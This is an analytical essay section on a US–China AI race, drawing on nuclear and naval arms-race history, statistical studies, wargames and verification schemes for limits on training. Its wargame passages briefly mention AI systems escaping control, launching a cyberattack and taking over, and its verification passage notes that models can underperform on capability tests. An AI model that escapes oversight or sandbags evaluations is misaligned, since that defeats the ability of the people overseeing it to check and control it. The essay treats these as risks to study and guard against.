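These ideas would reduce the temptation to strike, but they would also remove much of what restrains a state from racing. If nobody can sabotage or attack Arden's data centres, Belmar can't stop it from automating its research, however dangerous that is. Mazarr's approach is better if a lead in AI brings limited power and arrives slowly. But if one country could gain complete dominance, or lose control of its AI, resilience would protect the project that other countries most needed to stop.

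The two approaches also combine badly, because under MAIM rivals can take a state's efforts to make its AI projects more resilient as a warning sign. In a hypothetical case, a large training run in Arden fails one night, and its engineers can't tell whether Belmar interfered. Arden's ministers move the work to a fortified site, cut off outside access and shorten the safety tests so that they can finish before another failure. Belmar, which had done nothing, can no longer monitor the project and learns that the new site will soon be safe from anything short of a missile. Its ministers have a few weeks to choose between attacking, speeding up their own programme and trusting a rival they can no longer observe. Rehman and colleagues had a situation like this in mind when they warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

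## What do past arms races and exercises with human players show?

American officials were once in much the same position as Belmar's ministers. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. American officials couldn't see how many of these rockets the Soviets were building, and in 1958 intelligence analysts estimated that they could have as many as 500 by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

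The missile gap was in the United States' favor. In August 1960, a single mission by an American Corona spy satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. By September 1961, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still too high.

The false belief had helped to start the missile programmes, and Kennedy expanded them even after it was corrected. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines. The Air Force had asked for many more, and Congress was keen to pay.

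The early 1960s were probably the most dangerous years of the nuclear race, partly because the Soviet Union could not yet be sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. When Moscow threatened West Berlin in 1961, a White House aide, Carl Kaysen, worked out how a small surprise attack might destroy the Soviet long-range forces on the ground. Kennedy never ordered the attack. A year later the United States had about 25,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,300, few of which could reach American cities. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for this weakness, and the two countries came close to war.

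Kennedy and his advisers debated in secret for six days before announcing a naval blockade of Cuba. Several of them had at first wanted to bomb the missile sites. That December, Kennedy said they would probably have chosen less prudently if they had needed to act within the first 24 hours.

By the end of the decade both countries had many missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, so neither could expect to disarm the other. In May 1972 they signed two agreements. The first limited missile defences, which might have weakened the other side's ability to retaliate. The second froze the number of land-based missile launchers for five years, at 1,054 American and about 1,600 Soviet, and set separate ceilings for submarines.

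The freeze did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States had begun in 1970 to put several on each missile, and the Soviet Union followed. American strategic warheads rose from roughly 5,700 in 1972 to more than 9,000 by the end of the decade, while the Soviet total more than doubled. Each side also made its missiles more accurate, which put the other's silos at risk again. The world's nuclear stockpile peaked at about 70,000 weapons in 1986. Large cuts came only with the end of the Cold War, when the two countries agreed in 1991 to limit the strategic warheads themselves.

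### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany passed naval laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a battle fleet so strong that Britain would not risk fighting it. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, hoped Britain would then treat Germany with more respect. But Britain depended on imported food and saw a fleet across the North Sea as a threat to its survival.

In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which outclassed every other battleship, including Britain's own. Britain's lead in older battleships suddenly lost much of its value, and Germany could compete from a more equal start. A training method that needed far fewer chips could similarly reduce the value of the American lead in compute.

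Three years later the British Admiralty warned that Germany could have 17 ships of the new type by the spring of 1912, and possibly 21. The government had planned to order four ships that year, but after a public outcry it ordered eight. Germany had nine of the new ships in the spring of 1912.

Britain won the building race, spending about twice as much on its navy as Germany. When the war began in August 1914, Britain had 29 of these battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17. Germany had started to shift money to its army by 1912 because it also faced France and Russia on land. Talks in Berlin that February produced no naval agreement, mainly because Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war.

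The naval race helped push Britain towards France and Russia, but the danger in 1914 came more from Germany's expectation that it would lose an arms race with Russia on land. The war began with a crisis in the Balkans. By then Germany had lost the naval race and was more worried about Russia, which was expanding its army and railways. German generals expected that by about 1917 Russia would be too strong to defeat. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had already told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and that sooner would be better.

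After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan competed to build warships until the 1922 Washington treaty capped their battleships. The treaty held for more than a decade, but the navies began to compete in large cruisers, which it limited in size but not in number. Similarly, the 1972 missile agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited launchers but not warheads, and both countries went on adding warheads to their missiles.

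### The atomic bomb project after Germany fell behind

The United States began its atomic bomb project because it feared that Germany would build one. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in December 1938, and the following August Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. By 1942 the army was running the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and employed about 130,000 people at its peak.

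That same year, Germany decided not to attempt anything on that scale. In November 1944, the Allies learned how far behind Germany was when the physicist Samuel Goudsmit followed their troops into Strasbourg and read a leading German scientist's papers. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left the project soon afterwards because its original purpose was gone, but almost everyone else stayed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, later testified that its people had never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The laboratory tested a bomb in July, and the United States used two against Japan in August.

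The project had gained other purposes by then. The United States was still at war with Japan, some officials saw the bomb as leverage over the Soviet Union, and officials would have found it hard to tell Congress that $2 billion had bought nothing. A government that started an AI project out of fear of China might likewise find reasons to continue if China turned out to be far behind.

The physicists took some precautions despite their fear of Germany. In 1942 some of them worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations convinced them it could not. They were right, but in 1954 a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A laboratory can therefore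 check a system, conclude that it is safe, and still be wrong.

Secrecy delayed the Soviet atomic bomb less than Washington expected. Soviet spies had taken designs from Los Alamos, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, when American intelligence still considered 1953 the most likely date. In Hatz's review of nuclear analogies, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that rival AI teams would stay close behind the leader even if security were as tight as at Los Alamos. He therefore rejects plans to postpone safety research until just before powerful AI arrives, since the leader would have little time left for it.

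The bomb also made governments briefly willing to consider sweeping international controls. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. According to Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They expect the same problem with any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. In their account, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in keeping the bomb from other countries.

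### What held the nuclear standoff together?

Four main conditions sustained the nuclear standoff. Both sides had forces that could survive an attack, the weapons were large enough to count, satellites could count them, and each side usually had time to think and respond. AI training meets some of these conditions, but only in part.

The survival of a state's forces matters most and is the hardest condition to reproduce with AI. A submarine at sea could still destroy cities after its country had lost everything else. A government can hide copies of an AI model on storage drives and scatter chips across many sites, so its AI might survive an attack in some form. But the surviving AI would pose little threat to a rival with a far stronger one. For now, a state's nuclear weapons are what make it safe to fall behind in AI.

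Chips are about as easy to count as missile launchers, but counting them is a poorer guide to capability. The 1972 agreement limited launchers while the number of warheads on each kept growing, and the problem is worse for AI. If better methods doubled what each chip could achieve every year, a five-year freeze on the number of chips would still allow a 32-fold increase in effective training compute. The missile agreement helped because even several thousand more warheads could not remove the other side's ability to retaliate. A 32-fold increase in effective training compute might matter much more.

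Satellites disproved the missile gap because a missile needs a launcher, which has only one use, so photographs showing no launchers were reassuring. Photographs showing no new data centres are less reassuring, because a state could carry out dangerous AI research with the ones it already has.

Time mattered in past arms races. Kennedy had six days to choose a response in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and a state that broke the 1972 arms limits would have needed years to build enough missiles to change the balance. Kempkey and colleagues argue that proxy wars between the superpowers' allies never became wars between the superpowers themselves because leaders could communicate directly and had hours to make decisions, both sides recognised the same nuclear red lines, and patrons could keep their distance from the forces they backed. They warn that AI could leave less time for decisions and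 make it harder for a patron to deny involvement or restrain its allies.

The standoff also came close to failing. Kempkey and colleagues attribute the absence of nuclear war to "successful, and sometimes barely successful, management of continuously high risk". In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The Cold War is also a single case, so the fact that it ended without nuclear war is weak evidence of how often such rivalries would end peacefully.

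### Do arms races lead to war?

The political scientist Michael Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Scharre applied to AI, studied 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. He found that disputes between countries in an arms race were about 20 times as likely to end in war as other disputes. Paul Diehl re-examined the question in 1983 and found a much weaker connection between arms races and war.

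| Study | Disputes during an arms race | Of these, ended in war | Other disputes | Of these, ended in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 12 | 3 (25%) | 74 | 10 (14%) |

Wallace and Diehl got different results partly because they counted the world wars differently. Wallace treated each pair of opponents as a separate case, so a single war with many participants could account for many of his 23 cases. Diehl combined disputes that belonged to the same war, and counted an arms race only if both countries had raised military spending by at least 8 percent a year for three years. His numbers are very small. If one of the three arms-race disputes that ended in war had ended peacefully, the rates would have been 17 percent with an arms race and 14 percent without.

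Susan Sample compared the two approaches in 1997 and largely sided with Wallace. Sample found that great-power disputes during a mutual build-up were significantly more likely to lead to war, sometimes a few years later, but that this link largely disappeared once countries had nuclear weapons, as the United States and China both do.

All three started with disputes, which leaves out any arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding disputes. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this problem in 2005 by starting with pairs of rival states between 1816 and 1993, whether or not the rivals had a dispute. They still found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely.

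Even so, rivalry could be causing both the arms race and the war. Suppose there are 100 pairs of countries, 20 of which are bitter rivals. Half of the bitter rivals are in an arms race, but only 5 percent of the others are. Bitter rivals have a 30 percent chance of war and the others a 2 percent chance, whether or not they are in an arms race. Among the 14 pairs in an arms race, the average chance of war is 22 percent, while among the remaining 86 it is about 5 percent. A researcher who ignored rivalry would conclude that arms races quadruple the risk of war, although in this example they have no effect on it.

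A 2011 study by Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl partly fits this explanation. Arms races were much more common between established rivals, and they were linked to war mainly in the later stages of a rivalry. The race might then be a symptom of a long quarrel. It might also make the quarrel worse, as Russia's build-up did for German generals who feared that time was running out.

The American rivalry with China is older than the competition over AI training and includes Taiwan, trade and military power in the Pacific. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes the AI race as likely to intensify amid this broader competition. If the broader rivalry causes most of the danger, limiting chips would do little to prevent a war over Taiwan. It could still reduce the risk of accidents with unsafe AI, which none of these statistics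 measure.

### What happens when people play the AI race?

States have not raced to build AI before, so researchers have asked people to act out such a race. In the longest-running exercise, "Intelligence Rising", teams play governments such as the United States and China or companies such as Alphabet and Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) draws on 43 games played over four years.

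Players were often drawn into races, and good endings generally required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. International agreements emerged but tended to be fragile. Cyber theft and unexpected crises could change a game's direction. These findings come from structured interviews with the people who ran the games, so they describe what the facilitators thought was typical and don't measure how often players raced.

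TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. The team's decision is evidence of how people behave under pressure, but the higher risk of invasion came from the moderator and so reflects only what the game's designers believe.

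RAND runs a shorter exercise in which participants play the US president's senior security advisers. Girven, a member of the team, reports that policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders played for a combined total of more than 1,400 hours, in 52 sessions across nine scenarios. At two hours a session, that averages about 13 players per session.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the RAND scenario closest to an arms race. The scenario starts with intelligence reports that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached it already and asks the government for help. Participants had to judge whether both claims were true, much as Kennedy's officials had to judge the missile gap. They often favoured more investment and looser energy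 rules, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

Participants disagreed because they held different beliefs about AGI. Those who thought the first country to get it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. This matches the formal models. But nobody played China, so no group could find out whether China would respond to American restraint with its own.

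The other RAND reports cover racing in less depth. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which officials responded to a cyberattack by AI systems that had escaped control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) studies a biological crisis.

A participant in two games run by the AI Futures Project reported opposite outcomes. In one, a capable American president who was very worried about AI led an international agreement to pause, and humanity kept control easily. In the other, China's government was the capable and worried one, and the AI systems took over. China had less computing power and influence, and couldn't win over even economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose Washington. The game also began only about nine months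 before superintelligence. One of its organisers thought China could have pushed harder for a deal early on.

The second game also included missile strikes that destroyed much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then became more important, because each month's new chips added proportionally more to what remained. A government that attacked data centres to slow a rival could therefore make a fight over Taiwan more likely.

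These two games compare what each country could achieve if it wanted restraint. They provide little evidence about whether either would want it, because the organisers assigned that attitude in advance. There was also only one game of each kind, and bolder play by China might have changed the result.

Laboratory experiments are less realistic, but they let researchers control the rules. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, each player represented a company and competed against an anonymous opponent. In every round they chose to develop their technology safely or unsafely, and whoever had made the most development steps at the end won "technological supremacy". Games lasted at least five rounds and ten on average, so players couldn't plan around the final round. Players who fell behind tended to take more risks, as Khrushchev did in 1962. But the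 instructions described the game as a race for supremacy, which may have encouraged people to treat it as one.

### How far can such exercises be trusted?

Six runs are very few. Even if all six groups had recommended racing, up to 39 percent of similar groups might still recommend something else, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A review in War on the Rocks found that most wargames described as analytic had too few runs, lacked a proper control group, and did not adequately account for errors or bias. Players' backgrounds also affect the results in ways that are hard to measure. For example, people who study AI risk may find a pause more natural than a real cabinet would.

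A better test would give groups the same crisis but vary one fact. For example, half the groups could learn that China's safety tests were still running, while the other half learned nothing about them. If the informed groups raced less often across several dozen sessions, that would be some evidence that seeing a rival's restraint encourages restraint.

Real leaders would also have more to lose than the players. Cold War games about nuclear war had the same problem, and their results conflicted. Reid Pauly's 2018 study of declassified American games found that experienced officials were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even in desperate situations. But a 1983 game called Proud Prophet, which followed actual American war plans and involved the defence secretary, ended in a simulated nuclear war that killed about half a billion people.

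## Could the two sides verify a limit on training, and how long would it hold?

Even if two governments both wanted to hold back, each would need to know whether the other was keeping its word. They could agree to limit chips, training runs, what models can do, or how people use them, and inspectors would have to check something different for each.

| Limit on | What inspectors would check | What could escape them |
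|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, and counts in declared data centres | Chips that someone hid before the agreement began |
| Training runs | Power use, network traffic and records of each run | Runs at hidden sites, and better methods that need less compute |
| Capability | Tests of each new model | Models that nobody declares |
| Deployment | Which model is running, and what it is doing | Small hidden sites, since running a model takes few chips |

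Counting chips is the simplest verification task. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. A more technical option is to have each chip report its location.

Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing, so a limit on training runs also needs records. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check them. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model it is working on, a short code computed from the model's parameters. The developer keeps a full record of the run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors then choose a few stretches of the run, repeat the calculations and check whether the fingerprints match.

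Inspectors would need to rerun only a small share of a data centre's computations. Suppose they rerun a random 0.1 percent, and the operator has included 5,000 forbidden ones. The chance that they miss all of them is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7 percent. A large training run takes far more than 5,000 computations, so such sampling works well wherever inspectors have access.

Limits on capability and deployment are harder to check. A model can do worse on a test than in use, either because its developer trained it to or because the testers didn't know how to get its best performance. Deployment inside a laboratory leaves few traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers scanning all model inputs and outputs for signs of forbidden research. That would give real confidence only if the scans covered virtually every relevant group of chips. By the estimate used earlier,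 a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could run about 1,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

### How small a site could inspectors find?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. They divide the work into three jobs: making sure monitored chips aren't used for anything forbidden, keeping track of new chips, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

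New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them, and nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. Chips that are already monitored can also be controlled, because inspectors who can't tell what a chip is doing can insist on switching it off. But *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that switching chips off would make restraint much more expensive, since those chips couldn't serve paying customers either.

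Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A site this large needs big cooling equipment, which looks odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are of limited help because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night.

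These limits matter because a stricter rule is easier to break at a small site. Four of the eight proposals would ban training runs above a fixed size: two set it at 10^27 FLOP, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24. At 40 percent utilization, H100s would reach those limits in the following times:

| Banned above | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 9.5 months |
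| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 29 days |

A state is therefore quite unlikely to be able to break a ban on training above 10^27 FLOP using a site too small to see from orbit, but it could break a ban at 10^24 FLOP in a month with a data center that looks like a supermarket.

Better algorithms slowly turn the first case into the second. If the compute needed for a given ability fell fourfold each year, the governments would have to lower a limit of 10^27 FLOP to 10^24 within five years to keep banning the same models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that checks on declared chips can't prevent this progress, because researchers can find better methods at secret sites and use them there.

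These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but the upper end would be difficult. Public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, though intelligence agencies may know more.

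### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a verified agreement is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in *AI 2040* in July 2026. The plan is presented as a recommendation, not a forecast, and describes year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, describes a scenario in which the two governments declare their computing power in the late 2020s and the world stops training new models. To enforce this, the governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through sales records, and move nearly all of those to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side's auditors could inspect the other's work.

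Training resumes once these controls are in place. The two governments set a ceiling on what models may do and raise it together. They pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and spend the following years using it to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Companies would also have to publish their algorithms under a rule called "total research transparency" (*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*). Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the main benefit as learning which developments are dangerous in time to stop them. However, a hidden laboratory could read the published methods too.

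The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent of the world's 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000. If each matched an H100, they could in theory complete the example run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a month. But the chips would have to be scattered to stay hidden, and training across distant sites is difficult. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful run of that kind reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale.

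Beijing would also have more reason than Washington to worry about a small error in the count. If the United States has nine times China's compute, 1.5 percent of the American total equals 13.5 percent of the Chinese total.

Plan A calculates that a project using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that their uncertainty remains substantial. The risk from hidden chips is one reason the plan has a time limit. Another is that agreements tend to collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended it in 2023.

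Plan A assumes China would agree to a limit, partly because a country that is behind gains from an enforced tie. NIPP (2026), an American think tank on defence policy, argues instead that China benefits most if it slows everyone else while trying to speed up. It also objects that both governments treat AI, a general-purpose technology, as a weapon to count and cap. This is a fair objection to the idea that counting chips would settle the rivalry, but a weaker one to a narrow rule about the largest training runs, which need chips that inspectors can count.

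### Are the tools ready?

Plan A's monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, according to Astral Codex Ten. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimated that the first equipment would cost a few billion dollars and that the later cost would be 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre. These estimates come from people who want the plan to succeed. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet.

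The hardest technical task is to let a data centre run existing models while preventing it from training new ones. Plan A would remove the fast network that connects racks of chips and restrict the slower one. Racks that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, a full update is a terabyte, which would take 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second. Answers to customers are only text, so the restricted network could carry them easily. Developers can compress their updates and send them less often, so it is uncertain how much the restriction would slow training.

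Inspectors could also wipe the chips' memory regularly, so that nobody could build up a new model there bit by bit. Amodo Design, which develops such equipment and has an interest in the field's growth, describes an early test in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Wiping one rack took about 24 hours, and more than 100 terabytes of storage apparently remained. Moving the storage drives out of the rack might cut the time to under an hour. The company wants a team of outsiders to try to defeat these systems and publish the failures as well as the successes.

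Other work is at a similar stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether inspectors can tell what a chip is computing from the electric current it draws. It uses recordings from Nvidia H200 chips, including some where the operator hid training inside declared inference. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a device on the cable between a data centre and the outside world, which would record all traffic in a form both sides could trust. Cameras and chip counts are ready to use now, but methods for proving what a rival's chips are computing are still being researched.

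### Why openness is dangerous

Better equipment would not remove every obstacle. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse to let inspectors go anywhere at any time because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to help plan an attack. They use this to explain why rivals seldom limit their arms, even when an agreement would save both a great deal of money. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but a state could end that fear by accepting unrestricted inspections.

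An agreement therefore has to satisfy two requirements. The transparency requirement is that cheating must be likely enough to fail. Leaving out the discount that states apply to future gains, their condition is

*(λ + (1 − λ) × τ) × reward for complying ≥ λ × gain from arming − cost of arming*

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects it if it doesn't succeed. A state loses its reward whether its programme succeeds or is detected, because a successful programme soon becomes obvious.

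Suppose the reward is worth 20, new arms would be worth 100, and the programme costs 1. If the programme has a 10 percent chance of success, inspectors need a 39 percent chance of detecting it. If its chance of success rises to 20 percent, they need a 94 percent chance. So inspections must be far more intrusive for technology that a state can develop quickly, which is a problem if AI is speeding up AI research.

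The security requirement limits how open inspections can be. If inspections reveal so much that the other side would do better to attack or arm than to keep the agreement, the inspected state will refuse them. If inspections that catch more than 70 percent of cheating would reveal that much, an agreement is possible in the slower case above but not in the faster one. Coe and Vaynman show that without the security requirement, some agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat.

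The paper finds this problem in three very different periods. Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s even though it had little left to hide, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without them. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

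The same history suggests that an AI agreement would most easily cover large data centres, since satellites can find them without anyone's permission. But it would not cover what the chips inside them are doing.

#### Data centres and model weights

An inspector who walks through a data centre learns where its power and cooling systems are, which is what a saboteur would want to know. Plan A's whitesites would make this worse by gathering nearly all of a country's chips at locations its rival knows. If the agreement collapsed, each government would have a list of targets in the other's country. This vulnerability might discourage cheating, as the threat of sabotage is supposed to, but it would also make a surprise attack more rewarding.

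A model's weights (its parameters) are easier to protect than its owner's training methods. Suppose inspectors bring in a computer to repeat some of the calculations, and engineers limit what it could secretly send out to 1,000 bits a second. At that rate, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years, while leaking a 100-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 13 minutes.

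Plan A proposes publishing the methods so that there is nothing to steal. This would remove one reason to fear inspectors, but a country that leads in methods would have to give up that lead to get the agreement. Friedman adds that the system would still depend on trust, though its supporters hope it would not. Each side would have to trust the original declarations, the monitoring equipment and the people who settle disputes, and believe that the other side's inspectors were not spying.

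AI also lacks the features that have made other technologies easier to control. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is harder when inspectors cannot easily tell military uses from civilian ones, and when the technology is closely tied to the rest of the economy and the armed forces. AI does badly on both counts because civilian and military users share AI chips. But according to New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty over new leaders or unrest at home can still make arms control possible.

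### How long would a pause hold?

Suppose the two countries solved these problems and stopped developing more capable models. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that the pause would become harder to sustain every month, even if neither country cheated, because the supply of chips would keep growing. A country that broke the agreement later would have more chips and need less time to overtake its rival.

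#### How long it takes to catch up

Gan's model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows down as the gap shrinks. If the leader halts, the follower finishes the last stretch mostly by its own efforts, and

*months to catch up = ln(1 + u) / δ*

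where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If diffusion supplies four-fifths of the progress, u is 4. With δ at 13.4 percent, the follower needs 12 months to make up a lag of six.

The 12 months are an assumption, however. Gan takes both the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and calculates how strong diffusion must be to produce them. In the full model, where research also speeds up as AI improves, diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

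During the pause, both countries continue safety research and neither improves its models, so the gap between them stays the same. But compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so after a year a secret project could do research twice as fast. If the trailing country cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it cheated after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months.

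This catch-up time sets the response window, the time the leader has to discover the breach and restart its own work.

#### What it takes to deter cheating

Gan assigns each country a value for four outcomes. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5, a successful secret breakout 3.2, and an open race 1.0. A country that waits while its rival breaks out gets 0.6. If a country catches its rival in time, it restarts its own programme because racing is better than waiting, and both countries get 1.0.

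If *p* is the chance of catching a cheat within the response window, cheating is worth 3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1.0 × *p*. This falls to 2.5, the value of restraint, when *p* is 32 percent. Inspectors therefore don't have to be very good to make cheating worth less than restraint, because getting caught reduces the value of cheating from 3.2 to 1.0.

But they have less and less time. If inspectors would discover a breach at a steady average rate of *m* times a month, a 32 percent chance within a window of *w* months requires

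*m = 0.383 / w*

Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*. Restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than 1.5, which limits *m* to 0.0556. The shortest window that the countries can afford to monitor is therefore

*0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months*

Gan calls this the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below it after 18.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Months to catch up | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring |
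|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would prefer to race, because racing is worth 1.0 and restraint would be worth only 0.70 after they had paid the inspectors.

#### What would lengthen or shorten it

Halving the cost of monitoring cuts the critical window to 3.45 months and extends cooperation to month 31.8. The model ends there because the planned pause lasts 36 months, and a follower that cheated any later could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

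The two countries could also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors verify it. Gan estimates that this would reduce the risk of catastrophe under cooperation by about a third, from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. That makes restraint more valuable and cheating less tempting, so a window of 5.44 months is enough and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

Slow decisions have the opposite effect. If a government needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a breach, cooperation ends at month 10.9. The result is the same if compute doubles every three months instead of every six.

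An agreement is hardest between countries that are nearly equal. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader doesn't depend on diffusion, so it doesn't slow down as it gets closer and catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The countries would never agree at the original cost. They could start an agreement if the cost were halved, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months. Export controls that preserve the American lead in compute might therefore make a pause easier to sustain, if China would sign one while the controls were in force.

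### How much weight can the dates bear?

The dates are far less precise than they look, because Gan chose the four values and the monitoring cost for illustration and nobody has measured any of them. A growing stock of chips shortens the response window even when neither side's models improve, and this more general result is more robust. The window is shorter after two years than at the start in every variation Gan tries that has one.

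Several assumptions make the agreement look easier than it would be. One is that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Monitoring just strong enough to deter a rational government would also miss 68 percent of breaches, which might not satisfy a cabinet that thought one breach could be fatal. To reduce the share missed to 10 percent at the start of the pause, *m* would have to be 0.19. Each country would then lose 5.2 to monitoring, more than three times what it gains from restraint.

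Gan also leaves out the danger that Coe and Vaynman consider decisive, which is that inspections reveal military secrets. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, while Coe and Vaynman treat inspectors' budgets as negligible. We can roughly combine the two approaches by counting exposure as an extra monitoring cost. If exposure raised that cost by 50 percent, the critical window would be 10.3 months and cooperation would end around month 6. With an increase of about 75 percent or more, there would be no agreement.

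Gan also assumes that the follower has won once it passes the paused leader, which makes the agreement look more fragile. But in the model's simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months and then restarts still reaches the final stage of AI first, so the follower's breakout achieves little if only finishing first matters.

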